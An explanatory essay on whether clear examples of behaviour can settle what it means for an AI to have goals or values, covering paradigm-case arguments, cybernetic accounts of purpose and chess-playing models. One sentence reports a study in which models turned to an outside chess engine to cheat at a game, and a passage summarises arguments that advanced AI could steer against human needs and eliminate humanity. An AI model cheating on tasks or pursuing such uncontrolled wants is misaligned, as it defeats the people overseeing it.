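# Can examples of behaviour fix what it means for an AI system to have goals or values?

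## What is being claimed when an AI is said to want something?

People describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the same words they use for each other, saying that a chess program wants to win, that a video site's recommender aims to keep people watching, or that a chatbot values honesty. A statement that a system has a particular goal, desire or value is an attribution. Attributions appear in product announcements, research papers and arguments about whether advanced AI could endanger people, and the people who make them do not all mean the same thing.

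Writers give a definite meaning to the claim that an AI wants something in two broad ways. Some point to examples of behaviour. They treat a chess engine that wins however its opponent plays as a clear case of a system with a goal, and say that other systems have goals if they are like it. Others hold that "goal" and "value" mean little when applied to a machine without a theory of what goals and values are.

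### What training leaves in a system

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large collections of simple calculating units whose connections each have a numerical weight. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe training as the gradual adjustment of those weights. A loss function measures how badly the network did on an example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, over millions or billions of examples. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. Developers then train them further on sample conversations and on human rankings of their answers. Reinforcement learning scores actions with a reward and makes the rewarded actions more likely.

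Training produces a policy, the rule by which the system turns what it observes into actions. In a large model, that rule is spread over billions of numbers, none of them labelled as a goal such as "win" or "be helpful". The loss or reward is a measure that developers apply from outside the network, and it does not reveal what the policy is directed at. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that a model which learned by predicting text does nothing except predict text. This inference confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full account of what the system came to do. It is equally unsafe to infer that a network rewarded for winning has a policy directed at winning, because the policy may just happen to produce winning moves in the sort of position it encountered in training.

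### Goals, desires and values

A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is directed at. Accounts differ on what "directed at" means and on whether a goal must be something inside the system.

"Desire" usually suggests a mind, though philosophers disagree about how much of a mind it requires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out the main accounts in *AI Wellbeing*. On Robert Stalnaker's dispositional account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would help bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has desires when its behaviour makes good sense as that of a rational agent with those desires. On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a system incapable of pleasure would have no desires. Patrick Butlin, as reported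 by Millière and Buckner, distinguishes having desires from merely pursuing goals. On his view, a system is an agent if it can learn to select actions that help it reach a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most agents built on language models do not meet this standard, because their designers specify the goals.

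A value is more than a goal. It is a standing priority that shapes choices across many situations and has some weight against other priorities. Catching the 8.15 train is a goal, which ends once the train is caught or missed. Punctuality is a value if it affects which train a person picks, how long she stays at dinner and what she promises, and if it sometimes gives way to a friend in trouble. One episode can therefore be decent evidence of a goal and hardly any evidence of a value. A chess engine that gives up a rook for an attack on the king is weighing priorities in a sense, but only to serve a single outcome in a single game. Perhaps a value also requires endorsement. A smoker's craving is persistent and powerful, but if he would rather be rid of it, few people would list it among his values.

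### Meaning, nature and evidence

Someone who asks whether a chatbot wants to please its users may be asking about the meaning of "wants", that is, under what conditions it would be true to say that the chatbot wants this. She may be asking about the nature of the want, that is, whether what makes the claim true, if it is true, is a structure in the weights, a line in the instructions, or nothing beyond the pattern of behaviour. Or she may be asking about evidence, that is, what somebody would have to observe to be entitled to make the claim.

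Arguments about AI often answer one of these questions and assume another is settled. A sceptic points out that the chatbot is only multiplying matrices. That describes how the system works, and it bears on wanting only if "want" excludes things that work that way. The philosopher Henry Shevlin objects in *Three Frameworks for AI Mentality* (2026) that almost any complex information-processing system, including the human brain, can be described at the level of its algorithm, and that such a description does not rule out a psychological one. An enthusiast may cite the chatbot's statement that it would love to help. This is poor evidence, because a model that learned from human writing, which is full of such remarks, would produce them whether or not any matching state existed. Shevlin's example is an instance of the Claude model that ran a small vending business in the offices of its developer,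 Anthropic, and announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

The questions are still connected, because what a word means determines what counts as evidence that it applies. Shevlin separates "deep" mental concepts, which depend on how a state comes about inside the system, from "shallow" ones, which mostly do not. Mental imagery is fairly deep. Some people who report little or no imagery still do well at mentally rotating objects, and psychologists conclude that they do it without imagery, not that they have another kind. Shevlin counts belief and desire as comparatively shallow, and if he is right, stable behaviour can provide most of the evidence for them. Jerry Fodor, by contrast, held that beliefs and desires are relations to internal representations with a particular structure, so a system could always act as if it had desires and still have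 none.

Experts disagree about whether language models have beliefs and desires. At one end of the range that Millière and Buckner survey, ascribing such states to models is a category error; a more moderate view treats it as a useful fiction. At the other end, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that people's ordinary practice of saying that a model answered a question already justifies crediting it with the beliefs and intentions that answering involves. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein take an intermediate position. They find good evidence of internal representations but doubt that these amount to full beliefs, partly because a model's answers shift with the wording of the prompt. Shevlin groups the positions into three, which treat language models as mindless machines, mere roleplayers, or minimal cognitive agents with beliefs and desires and perhaps little else. He is drawn to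 the third, largely because a role normally has an actor behind it with real intentions, and the roleplay view identifies no such actor. He grants that the verdict depends on one's theory of mental states. Millière and Buckner attribute much of the polarisation to people using the same psychological terms in different senses and leaving their assumptions about the mind unstated.

### Clear cases, theories, and two strengths of "want"

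The meaning of a word can be explained with examples or with a general statement. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes a physicist who explains "engine" in both ways. The physicist first points to a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel as engines, and then to a rock as something that is not one. The first three are exemplars, or clear instances of the word. The rock is a contrast case, a clear non-instance that shows where the word stops applying. When pressed, the physicist adds that an engine is anything that converts non-mechanical energy into motion. This is a theoretical account, a general statement that can decide cases unlike the exemplars. For example, it rules out a water wheel, which only passes on the motion of the water,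 whereas the contrast with the rock does not settle that case.

Philosophers have long disputed whether clear cases can also prove that a word truly applies to something. The argument that they can is called the paradigm-case argument. Critics say the method faces a dilemma when the word is "goal" or "value", because simple examples establish too little to matter and human examples require a theory of which human features must carry over.

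That charge reflects a difference in how much speakers mean by "wants". In the thin sense, the word requires only a pattern of behaviour, such as reaching an outcome despite obstacles. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word in this way in *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the same website. They mean that an AI will behave as though it wants things, steering towards certain outcomes and adapting when circumstances change, and they leave open whether it has anything like human feelings. In the rich sense, a want is more like a person's, in that it lasts from one situation to the next, draws on beliefs and has some link to feeling. A thin claim is easier to establish than a rich one, but less follows from it. Shevlin's distinction between "shallow" and "deep" is slightly different, because it concerns how far the truth of a claim depends on inner workings rather than how much the speaker is claiming.

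### Two chess players

A chess engine is a program that plays by search and evaluation. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes how the search explores candidate moves and the replies to them, and an evaluator scores how good each resulting position is for one side, in hundredths of a pawn. People wrote the evaluator by hand for Deep Blue, the first machine to defeat a world champion. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines today, uses a neural network instead.

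A chess engine beats any human player, whatever the human tries, so an onlooker who cannot guess its next move can still predict checkmate. Soares's LessWrong post *Ability to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks Correlates with Wanting* cites this kind of program as showing a certain type of want-like behaviour, since winning no matter how the opponent moves is the same thing as reliably steering the board into checkmate. One commenter objected that the program does not want to win, because it will not try to stop him if he flips the board over or refuses to move its pieces for it. He and Soares agree about what the engine does, but differ on whether its indifference to a flipped board counts against its having a goal or only shows that the goal concerns positions in the game and not the physical board.

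The other case is a language-model assistant instructed to win at chess. General models are weaker players than engines. Bhaskar and colleagues put GPT-5.6 Sol at a rating of 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, against 2730 for the median grandmaster in fast games on the site Lichess. But general models can give reasons for their moves, and they can do more about a chess game than choose moves. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, had several models play a restricted version of Stockfish over twenty rounds of revision. The models' weights stayed fixed and they began each game with no memory of earlier conversations, but between rounds they could study their training games and save code and notes for later use. In one run Claude Fable 5 wrote its own chess engine and repaired it after particular failures. After throwing away winning positions, it changed how the engine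 treated repeated positions, which can end a game in a draw. After failing to win an endgame while ahead, it gave the engine more time to search in endgames. In the harder of the two chess settings, the model's score on games it could not learn from rose from 37.5% to an average of 73.3% over the last five rounds. Others improved little or not at all. In one run GPT-5.5 kept leaving itself notes to load its saved program at once, but still spent its first steps listing and reading files.

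All sides can accept that record, and also that the target came from the instruction, since the same model will translate a lease if instructed to. Small changes in wording can also affect what a model does. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that rewording one sentence of a chess prompt sharply reduced how often models turned to an outside engine for help.

People disagree about how to describe this behaviour. The assistant may want to win, it may want to do what the user asks, which in this case is to win, or it may have no wants and merely carry out a procedure. It is also unclear what "the assistant" refers to. Once the model has written an engine and lets it choose the moves, the engine accounts for part of the pattern of winning against all replies, while the model makes the repairs after each failure. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that a model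 with no goals of its own could sit inside a larger system that does behave as if it wanted something, so the answer depends on which system one is asking about. Shevlin thinks language models have a stronger claim to beliefs than the chess computer in Dennett's example, because their belief-like states cover nearly every subject and combine to guide action, while the computer's are confined to chess. He also notes that much of what a model picks up from a user disappears with the conversation, which is awkward for anyone who thinks wants in the rich sense last.

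### What depends on the answer

Attributing a goal to an AI is useful mainly because it helps us predict what the AI will do in conditions nobody has yet observed. Suppose the user forbids the assistant to write an engine. If its goal is to win, we might expect it to look for another way to do so, whereas we would expect it to play on and lose if its goal is to do what the user wants. The games it has already played may fit both goals. The online essay *Chess Bots Do Not Have Goals* makes the related point that many ways an engine could rank outcomes look like trying to win when only legal moves are considered, but few would look like that in the wider world.

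Arguments about AI risk depend on such predictions. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, summarises their case as follows: one can view advanced AI as though it had desires of its own, those desires will conflict with human needs, and the AI will be capable of eliminating humanity. The post then asks whether people should reason about AI in that way. A commenter on Soares's post argued that the difficulty lies in the word "want". If a system wants something only in the sense that it finds good strategies for whatever the prompt names, then a new prompt changes what it wants, but the risk arguments need wants that people can neither control nor test for. This objection shows that success at long tasks is not by itself proof of such wants, though they may still arise. Checking for them is also hard. Yudkowsky and Soares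 say of steering that no simple score that is hard to game measures how far an AI is aiming where its developers intended.

Claims about AI welfare also depend on what counts as a desire. On one leading theory, a life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied, so a system with desires could be better or worse off. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to "language agents", which are language models with added memory and planning, like the simulated villager in one experiment who decided to hold a Valentine's Day party and invited the neighbours. They argue that such an agent has desires on dispositional and interpretationist accounts, and so may already have welfare. On the hedonic theory, it has none unless it can feel pleasure. They do not claim to have proved the point, but think the uncertainty alone is reason to reconsider how people treat these systems. Their argument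 also shows that a loose definition can cause a problem. By Stalnaker's standard, even a simple reinforcement-learning agent may qualify as having beliefs. A reader who doubts that it has welfare must say either that its states are not really beliefs and desires, or that satisfying desires in so thin a sense does not make a life go well.

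## Can clear cases prove that a word applies?

In the 1940s and 1950s, some philosophers in Britain and the United States thought that clear cases could prove that a word applies to something, as well as explain what it means. They reasoned that if speakers learn "see", "certain" or "free" from particular situations, nobody can show that the word is true of nothing. This reasoning, called the paradigm-case argument, grew out of ordinary language philosophy, which approached philosophical problems through the everyday use of the words involved. It was aimed at sceptics, who deny that things of some familiar kind exist or happen.

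G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, had long answered sceptics with examples. If someone held that nobody knows anything about material objects for certain, he would reply that they both knew for certain that there were several chairs in the room. His former student Norman Malcolm tried to explain why this was a good reply in "Moore and Ordinary Language", an essay for Schilpp's collection *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore* (1942). Malcolm took Moore to be reminding people how they speak. Someone driving fast past a field may properly say it is highly probable that the plants are tomatoes. People would laugh if a gardener who had sowed the seed, watered the plants and picked the ripe fruit said the same thing. English speakers use "certain" in the gardener's case, and a philosopher who refuses to use it there is not disputing any fact about the plants.

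The strongest argument in Malcolm's essay concerns words that nobody could explain without samples. Against a philosopher who says that space is unreal, it runs as follows:

1. If space is unreal, nothing has ever been to the left of anything else.
2. People understand the expression "to the left of", and the philosopher must understand it too in order to deny that it applies.
3. Nobody can learn the expression from a definition alone. A learner has to meet real instances of one thing being to the left of another.
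4. Such instances have therefore existed, and the philosopher is wrong.

The argument depends on step 3, but Malcolm did not claim that step 3 holds for every word. His exception was "ghost". A parent can explain "ghost" in words the child already knows, so the fact that people understand it is no reason to think ghosts have ever existed.

The philosopher might answer that "to the left of" contains a hidden contradiction, like "round square", and so applies to nothing. Malcolm replied that an expression with an established descriptive use is never contradictory in that use. Even "it is and it isn't" is a fair answer to "Is it raining?" if there is a very light mist. Donnellan (1967), in *Paradigm-Case Argument*, was less confident, because "time machine" is an ordinary expression in Malcolm's sense, and it is not so implausible that someone might find a contradiction in the idea.

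### The willing bridegroom

Antony Flew applied the argument to free will in two papers of 1955, "Philosophy and Language" and "Divine Omnipotence and Human Freedom". His example was a man who, under no social pressure, marries the girl he wants to marry. People can learn the phrase "of his own freewill" from cases like this one, so Flew concluded that no argument whatever could show that nobody acts of his own free will. Kevin Lynch, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments*, sets out the reasoning in the form that Flew had reached by 1982:

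1. As a plain matter of fact, some men marry the women they want to marry without threats or pressure.
2. Such marriages are paradigm cases of acting freely, because speakers ordinarily call them free and explain the phrase by means of them.
3. Some people therefore act freely.

In 1955 Flew had made the stronger claim that no one could explain the phrase unless such cases occurred. Lynch points out that a teacher could instead define the phrase or describe an imaginary wedding, and he cites Roderick Chisholm's "Philosophers and Ordinary Language" (1951) for the point about imaginary cases. If parents arranged every marriage, the story of the willing bridegroom would still explain the phrase just as well, though it would fit no actual groom. The conclusion therefore depends on the observed fact in step 1 as well as on the meaning of the words.

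Flew's later form of the argument does not require that anyone learn the phrase "free will" from real samples. This is an advantage, since the phrase does not seem to be learned that way, as "yellow" is. But the argument depends heavily on step 2, and most of the critics attacked that step.

### Whole communities can be wrong

Everyone in a village might agree which women are witches, and adults might teach children the word by pointing to those women. The word would then have a settled use. But if a witch is someone who harms her neighbours by magic, none of the women is a witch, and the villagers' agreement doesn't change that.

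Malcolm had already given part of an answer. People can explain "witch", like "ghost", in other words, so his argument didn't cover it. He also distinguished two ways of making a false statement. People who said that the earth was flat used "flat" correctly, but they were mistaken about the earth and expected a ship sailing west to fall off the edge. In the second case, two people see an animal clearly and agree about all its features. One concedes that everyone calls such an animal a fox, yet insists that the correct word is "wolf". He has no fact about the animal to appeal to, and Malcolm thought his position absurd. The slogan "ordinary language is correct language" was only about this second kind of mistake.

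Critics often missed this. Bertrand Russell mocked ordinary language philosophers by recalling that people once commonly believed the sun to be smaller than the Peloponnese. Henson replied in *Ordinary Language, Common Sense, and the Time-Lag Argument* that this example concerns common beliefs, which Malcolm had never said must be true. The villagers, likewise, understand the word but are mistaken about the women.

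The reply concedes that correct use guarantees a true statement only when the speakers also have their facts right, and the sceptic may be saying that they do not. A. J. Ayer and John Passmore pressed this objection by noting that people can learn a word from examples and from a description at the same time. In Lynch's illustration, the members of a superstitious society explain "miracle" by citing their leader's sudden recovery from a grave illness. The recovery happened, but they also believe that a spirit caused it, and if no spirit did, it was not a miracle. Passmore thought "free will" was like this. In his view, speakers have learned that a free act comes from an uncaused act of will, and they call the bridegroom free because they assume that he meets this condition.

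Lynch answers that Passmore needs some evidence about what speakers assume. A man who calls the recovery a miracle will admit, if asked, that he was thinking of a god or spirit. A wedding guest who says the bride married of her own free will is much less likely to admit to meaning that nothing in the past determined her choice. The guest may think that love caused one groom to say "I do" and that fear caused another to say it at a shotgun wedding, and still call only the man in love free. Lynch adds that Monroe and Malle (2010) surveyed ordinary speakers and found ideas similar to Flew's. Flew seems to me to have the better case here, but it depends on an inquiry into what speakers take for granted, which somebody would have to repeat for each new word.

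An example can be closely connected with the meaning of a word and still leave room for doubt about whether the word applies. Donnellan imagines a man who doubts that there are elephants and whose friends take him to a zoo. He agrees that the animals look just like elephants, but says that they are camels with padding and false noses. He is probably wrong, but he plainly understands the word "elephant". To prove him wrong, Flew and Malcolm would need cases in which speakers have more than good evidence. Wittgenstein thought there were such cases, as when someone in a well-lit room looks straight at a man sitting in a chair. Donnellan left it open whether even that person could be mistaken.

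### Spies, bridegrooms and desks

Watkins (1957), in *Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument*, doubted that people learn the disputed words by pointing. A parent can teach "red" by pointing to pillar boxes, but nobody could teach "spy" by pointing to spies, because spies try not to look like spies. Conceivably, everyone ever convicted of spying was innocent. People can see that a mosquito is an insect, but they can't see in the same way that it causes malaria. Nor can they see that a smiling bridegroom is free in the way they can see that a pillar box is red. Watkins grouped "freewill" with "cause", "unpredictable" and "creativity" as words with a theoretical meaning, which people learn from explanations.

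Watkins also complained that the argument proved far too much. "Miracle" is a meaningful word, so by Flew's reasoning there should have been miracles, yet Watkins gathered that Flew was sceptical about them. Watkins traced the error to loose talk about the "use" of a word. C. K. Grant, in *Polar Concepts and Metaphysical Arguments*, had distinguished an expression's place in a language system from its actual role in a natural language. Watkins concluded from this that a word can have a place in the language, and so a meaning, even when it applies to nothing in the world.

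Watkins finished with a dilemma. If "free act" simply means an act like the bridegroom's, then calling his marriage free is true by definition and cannot rebut anyone. Watkins thought Susan Stebbing had made this mistake in answering the physicist Arthur Eddington, who had denied that desks are really solid. If "solid" means having the consistency of things like desks, then telling someone that desks are solid gives them no information. If the marriage is instead only a plausible illustration of a free act, then the claim that it was free is a factual one that might be false, and the sceptic can still doubt it.

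Flew's later version deals with some of this. It needs the separate premise that the relevant events took place, so it does not by itself prove that there are miracles. Whether anyone ever turned water into wine is disputed. Its conclusion is also not a tautology, because there might have been no unforced marriages, and we know by observation that there are some.

Watkins's complaint about illustrations is harder to answer, because Flew needs step 2 to be safe from the sceptic's arguments. His best defence, which Lynch spells out, compares the use of a word to a rule in a game. A chess move can be correct or incorrect under the rule that bishops move diagonally, but it makes no sense to ask whether the rule itself is correct. In the same way, if English speakers customarily call unforced marriages free, then a statement that follows the custom is true, provided the speaker has the facts right.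 A sceptic can recommend a different custom for practical or moral reasons but cannot show that the present one is false. I find this persuasive for "orange" and "fox". It works for "free" only if speakers apply the word to such marriages because nobody forced the couple, and not because of some further belief about causes. Passmore disputed that this is why they apply it.

Other critics accepted Flew's conclusion but said that it did not matter. Arthur Danto agreed that in ordinary talk "Smith married of his own free-will" means roughly that no angry father was pointing a shotgun at him, but thought this had nothing to do with the metaphysical problem of freedom. An article in Philosophy Now, *Human Freewill and Divine Predestination*, shows how the two questions can be separated. Martin Luther acted of his own free will, in the everyday sense, when he told the Diet of Worms that he could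 do no other, and this is compatible with God's having predestined him to say it. Lynch objects that philosophers who write about free will seldom warn readers that they mean something special by it. The everyday sense also matters to them, since people hold a man less responsible for a terrible act when they learn that he did not do it of his own free will. That is fair, but we cannot answer a philosopher who does state a special sense by giving examples of the everyday one.

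### Good apples

J. O. Urmson raised a different doubt in "Some Questions Concerning Validity" (1953). According to Donnellan, Urmson argued that some words do more than classify things. Someone who calls an apple good also approves of it. A person can know which apples others call good and still think that their standards are faulty and that they would do better to prefer another kind. Telling him that everyone calls these apples good doesn't answer his objection.

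Urmson was thinking of sceptics about induction, which is reasoning from past cases to future ones. Such a sceptic can admit that the inductive reasons people call good really do differ from the ones they call bad. The sceptic asks whether people should trust the ones they call good. According to The Information Philosopher's *The Paradigm-Case Argument*, Flew accepted Urmson's restriction and conceded that no judgement of value follows from what people value or from how they define their value words.

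Donnellan suspected that the same trouble explains why philosophers felt uneasy about the bridegroom. People use "free" to mark a real difference between choices, which no sceptical argument will remove, but they also praise and blame people according to that difference. If all choices turned out to be the product of heredity and conditioning, people could still sort them as before, but calling a choice "free" might no longer seem to justify praise or blame.

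The implication for the word "value" is not obvious, because speakers use it in more than one way. "She values punctuality" is a description, and a friend who thinks punctuality a petty obsession can sincerely say it. Clear cases should be able to teach this use about as well as they teach "stubborn" or "shy". But speakers also use the noun to express some respect. When they say that others ought to respect someone's values, they are asking for more than they would ask on behalf of a smoker's craving. Urmson's restriction applies to this use, so no number of clear cases of people with values can settle whether a particular standing priority is good, or whether anyone else should defer to it.

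### Which feature does the teacher mean?

Malcolm and Flew both assumed that a learner who sees an example can tell what the teacher means by it. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), remarked that a learner can always take a definition by example in more than one way. Suppose a father points to a pillar box and says "red" to a child who knows no colour words. The child may think "red" means that colour, that shape, a place for posting letters, or anything made of iron, since the father would point in the same direction whichever he meant.

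More examples will help. If the father also calls a bus and a scarf "red", the child can drop the idea about letters, and if he says that a green pillar box is not red, she can drop the one about shape. Some possibilities will remain, since the pillar box, the bus and the scarf are also all brightly coloured and made by people. A similar problem about following a rule comes up when people try to infer a goal from behaviour. Wittgenstein thought that pointing works well when the learner already knows what sort of word to expect. For example, the father can say "this colour is called red" if the child already knows what colours are, but she did not learn what colours are from looking at the pillar box.

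Children soon learn what "red" means because they get plenty of practice and correction, but disputed words can stay ambiguous. Flew and Passmore could have agreed that a groom's decision to marry was a clear case of a free act, while Flew meant that nobody forced him and Passmore meant that nothing caused his decision.

### Cases unlike the examples

This disagreement starts to matter when someone produces a new kind of case. Alasdair MacIntyre (1957) supposed that the bridegroom had fallen in love because of a hypnotist's suggestion. This bridegroom is under no social pressure and marries the girl he wants to marry, so he fits Flew's description, but MacIntyre denied that he acts of his own free will. MacIntyre then argued that there is no relevant difference between explaining a man's love by hypnosis and by his glands, which casts doubt on whether the ordinary bridegroom is free either.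 As Lynch observes, one can equally well argue that the ordinary bridegroom is free and, since there is no relevant difference, so is the hypnotised one. Flew's example alone gives no reason to prefer either argument.

Malcolm allowed for something like this in 1942. He called a word vague if there are many situations in which people who know the word and all the facts still cannot decide or agree whether it applies. He granted that even words with clear meanings have a few such situations. A biologist who finds no sharp line between the animate and the inanimate should not conclude that all matter is animate, because fish are still animate and rocks are still not. That seems right, but it does not help the biologist classify the cases in between. When two people quarrelled over the fox, Malcolm could settle the matter by citing what everybody calls such animals. With a new kind of thing,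 there may be no custom to cite, and people can disagree about it without being mistaken about the facts or about English.

The argument still has some force against a person who says that a familiar word applies to nothing. Donnellan points out that, whatever a sceptic about seeing concludes, people will still need to distinguish what they have been calling real objects from what they have been calling hallucinations, and they will still mostly agree about which is which. The words have a use, and some cases within that use are not seriously in doubt, provided that speakers are right about the facts. But to extend the word to something unfamiliar, speakers need to know which features made the clear cases clear. Lynch notes that the examples alone do not show which features these are, and Max Black thought that paradigm cases were only a "jumping-off point" for working out the rules that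 govern a term. If it is established usage to say that a chess engine has the goal of winning, the argument gives some reason to accept that it has that goal in whatever sense the usage supports, but no way of telling whether a very different kind of system has goals too.

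## Why define AI goals by examples of behaviour?

Examples of behaviour are a practical way to explain an AI's goals because observers can agree on what a system does while disagreeing about what a mind is. They can check, for instance, whether a missile turns when its target turns. Engineers began to describe machines this way in the 1940s, more than a decade before the phrase "artificial intelligence" came into use.

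### The homing torpedo

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay that helped to found cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things regulate themselves. In that essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study any object through its inputs and outputs, ignoring its internal organisation. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event.

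Their clear example of purpose was a torpedo that seeks its target. They contrasted it with a roulette wheel, which people build to have no purpose, and with a clock, which has a purpose for its maker but does not move towards any particular final state. They also contrasted it with a gun. A soldier can aim a gun or fire it at random, so hitting the target is the soldier's goal and not part of how the gun works.

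The torpedo works by negative feedback: signals from the target correct its course according to how far off it is. Rosenblueth and colleagues graded purposeful behaviour by its use of feedback and prediction. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct itself on the way. An amoeba follows a source continuously but doesn't anticipate where the source is going, whereas a cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be. Feedback can also go wrong when a machine overshoots its target, as it may swing back too far and then further still. The same happens to the hand of a patient with a damaged cerebellum who tries to lift a glass of water.

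They admitted that their definition of purpose was vague and "operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept because it drew what they thought was a useful distinction between torpedoes and clocks, and because they were sure it applied in one case. They considered it a physiological fact that a person who decides to drink from a glass chooses that purpose and not the muscle contractions.

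Later philosophers tried to make the definition more exact, and most settled on two criteria, which Tugby (2024) states in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It is persistent if it makes up for disturbances, within some range, that would otherwise have kept it from the outcome. A hunting falcon and a heat-seeking missile both meet these criteria. Neither criterion depends on a designer's intentions, so a machine that came about by accident could have a goal, and a weapon could hunt innocent people even though its designer never intended it to.

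### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl also has both marks, since it reaches the bottom from any point on the side and returns there after a push. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considers it obvious that a woodpecker hunting for grubs has a goal and that the marble and a pendulum coming to rest do not. Many other things settle into a steady state as the marble does.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel, who defended the cybernetic approach, conceded that if all of these things have goals, "goal-directed" applies to nearly every process and distinguishes nothing. Bedau argues against the view that the marble has a goal only if somebody cares where it ends up. On that view, he says, undiscovered organisms would have no goals, and caring about a marble would be enough to give it one.

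The remaining option is to add a condition that the marble fails, and Bedau goes through several, most of them readings or repairs of Nagel's proposals:

- At least two independent variables must govern the system. This excludes an ideal pendulum, but it lets in a pendulum on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature.
- At least two independent forces must restore the system to its goal. The rubber pendulum now fails, but a steel bob with a magnet beneath it passes, since gravity and magnetism both pull it back.
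- The restoring forces must also be coordinated. This excludes the magnet, along with the kidneys and muscles that keep a mammal's blood at about 90% water, which were supposed to be a model case of a goal-directed system.
- The system's own structure must bring about the balance between disturbing and restoring forces. A steam engine holds its speed only while its governor is connected. Unfortunately, a marble returns to the centre only while the bowl is in one piece.

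Bedau concludes that no account of goals can succeed if it leaves out value, meaning what is good or bad for something. Each proposed condition fails because it conflicts with a clear case. For example, nobody needs a theory to see that adding a magnet doesn't give a pendulum a goal. This supports trusting examples more than definitions, even if one rejects Bedau's conclusion. But it also raises a problem for extending the examples to new machines, because after several attempts nobody had said what the missile and the kidneys share that the marble lacks.

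### From thermostat to language model

Yudkowsky and Soares use "wants" in a thin sense that is close to the cybernetic one. In *Learning to Want*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect that an AI that wants something will steer reliably and adapt, and will also anticipate obstacles and stay on target. They explain the definition with a series of cases in *The Road to Wanting*, on the same website.

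The series begins with a contrast case, a rock that rolls downhill until the first ravine stops it. If an object kept changing course to avoid ravines and get to the bottom of the mountain, Yudkowsky and Soares would say it behaved as though it wanted to be lower down. A thermostat shows a little of this behaviour. It keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in many kinds of weather by switching on the heating below that range and the cooling above it. A bending strip of metal is enough to control it. The thermostat doesn't predict anything, search for a better method or learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely.

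The next case is the digger wasp, which drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to fetch the cricket. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches while a wasp was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again, and Fabre reported that he could make her repeat this forty times. Many later retellings left out his finding that a wasp in another colony took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares think this second wasp seems more purposeful, because she gave up a method that had failed for one that worked. They admit that she may only have been following a slightly less rigid set of rules.

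Animal psychologists use a similar test. An experimenter can train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. The experimenter takes it as evidence of a goal if the rat soon stops running to the old place, and of a habit if it keeps going there. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour is perhaps the ability to guide behaviour flexibly by combining a goal with knowledge of the world. The paper treats a goal as a mental state, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not require, but by either standard the second wasp would be a better example of goal-directed behaviour than the first.

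The series continues with a spider, which may build its web mostly by following a recipe, and a beaver, which may treat a leak in its dam as something to stop by whatever means work. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are guessing about beavers. Their clearest comparison is between a driver who has memorised the turns from home to work and one who has learned the street map. Both arrive on an ordinary day, but if the council closes a road, only the second driver can be expected to work out another route.

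A chess engine searches for moves that lead to a win, so within the game it is like the second driver. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the engine's aims from those of its makers. Deep Blue's engineers wanted to beat Garry Kasparov for scientific fame and promotion at IBM, while Deep Blue steered the position on the board and did not aim to advance anyone's career.

Language models are the hardest case in the series. *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, also on the book's website, warns against crediting a model with wants because it is good at imitating people. Under the behavioural definition, whether a model has goals depends on how it deals with obstacles. In the chess study by Singh and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 behaved like the wasp that caught on, repairing its chess engine after particular failures. GPT-5.5 kept ignoring its own notes in one run, which was more like the wasp that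 did not catch on.

The series also suggests an answer to the problem of the marble. Yudkowsky and Soares treat wanting as a matter of degree, and the marble has very little of it, because it recovers from only one kind of disturbance, always by rolling downhill, and a small ridge in the bowl would stop it. A scale can apply to everything and still be useful, as temperature does, which addresses Nagel's fear that the concept would become useless if it applied to everything. But the question "Does it want anything?" then no longer has a yes-or-no answer. Someone must decide which obstacles count and how many a system has to overcome, and the examples don't settle either question.

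Some researchers look for goals inside neural networks by training a probe, a small program that learns to detect a property from a network's internal activity, on common examples of goal-directed systems. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that nobody can properly check how robust the probe is without exact criteria for goal-directedness. Two systems may also both pursue cheese by radically different internal means, so a probe trained on one may not detect the goal in the other.

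### "Computers don't want"

The October 2025 post on Computational Complexity rejects this way of talking. The blogger thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, an idealised device that only follows simple instructions, using input and memory, and so has no wants. Its behaviour can still be very hard to understand, because Rice's theorem shows that no general method can work out from a program's code what its output will be like. But the blogger thinks that people should not mistake their failure to understand an algorithm for evidence that it has desires. If an AI seems to pursue goals, that is a property of its training and doesn't show independent agency.

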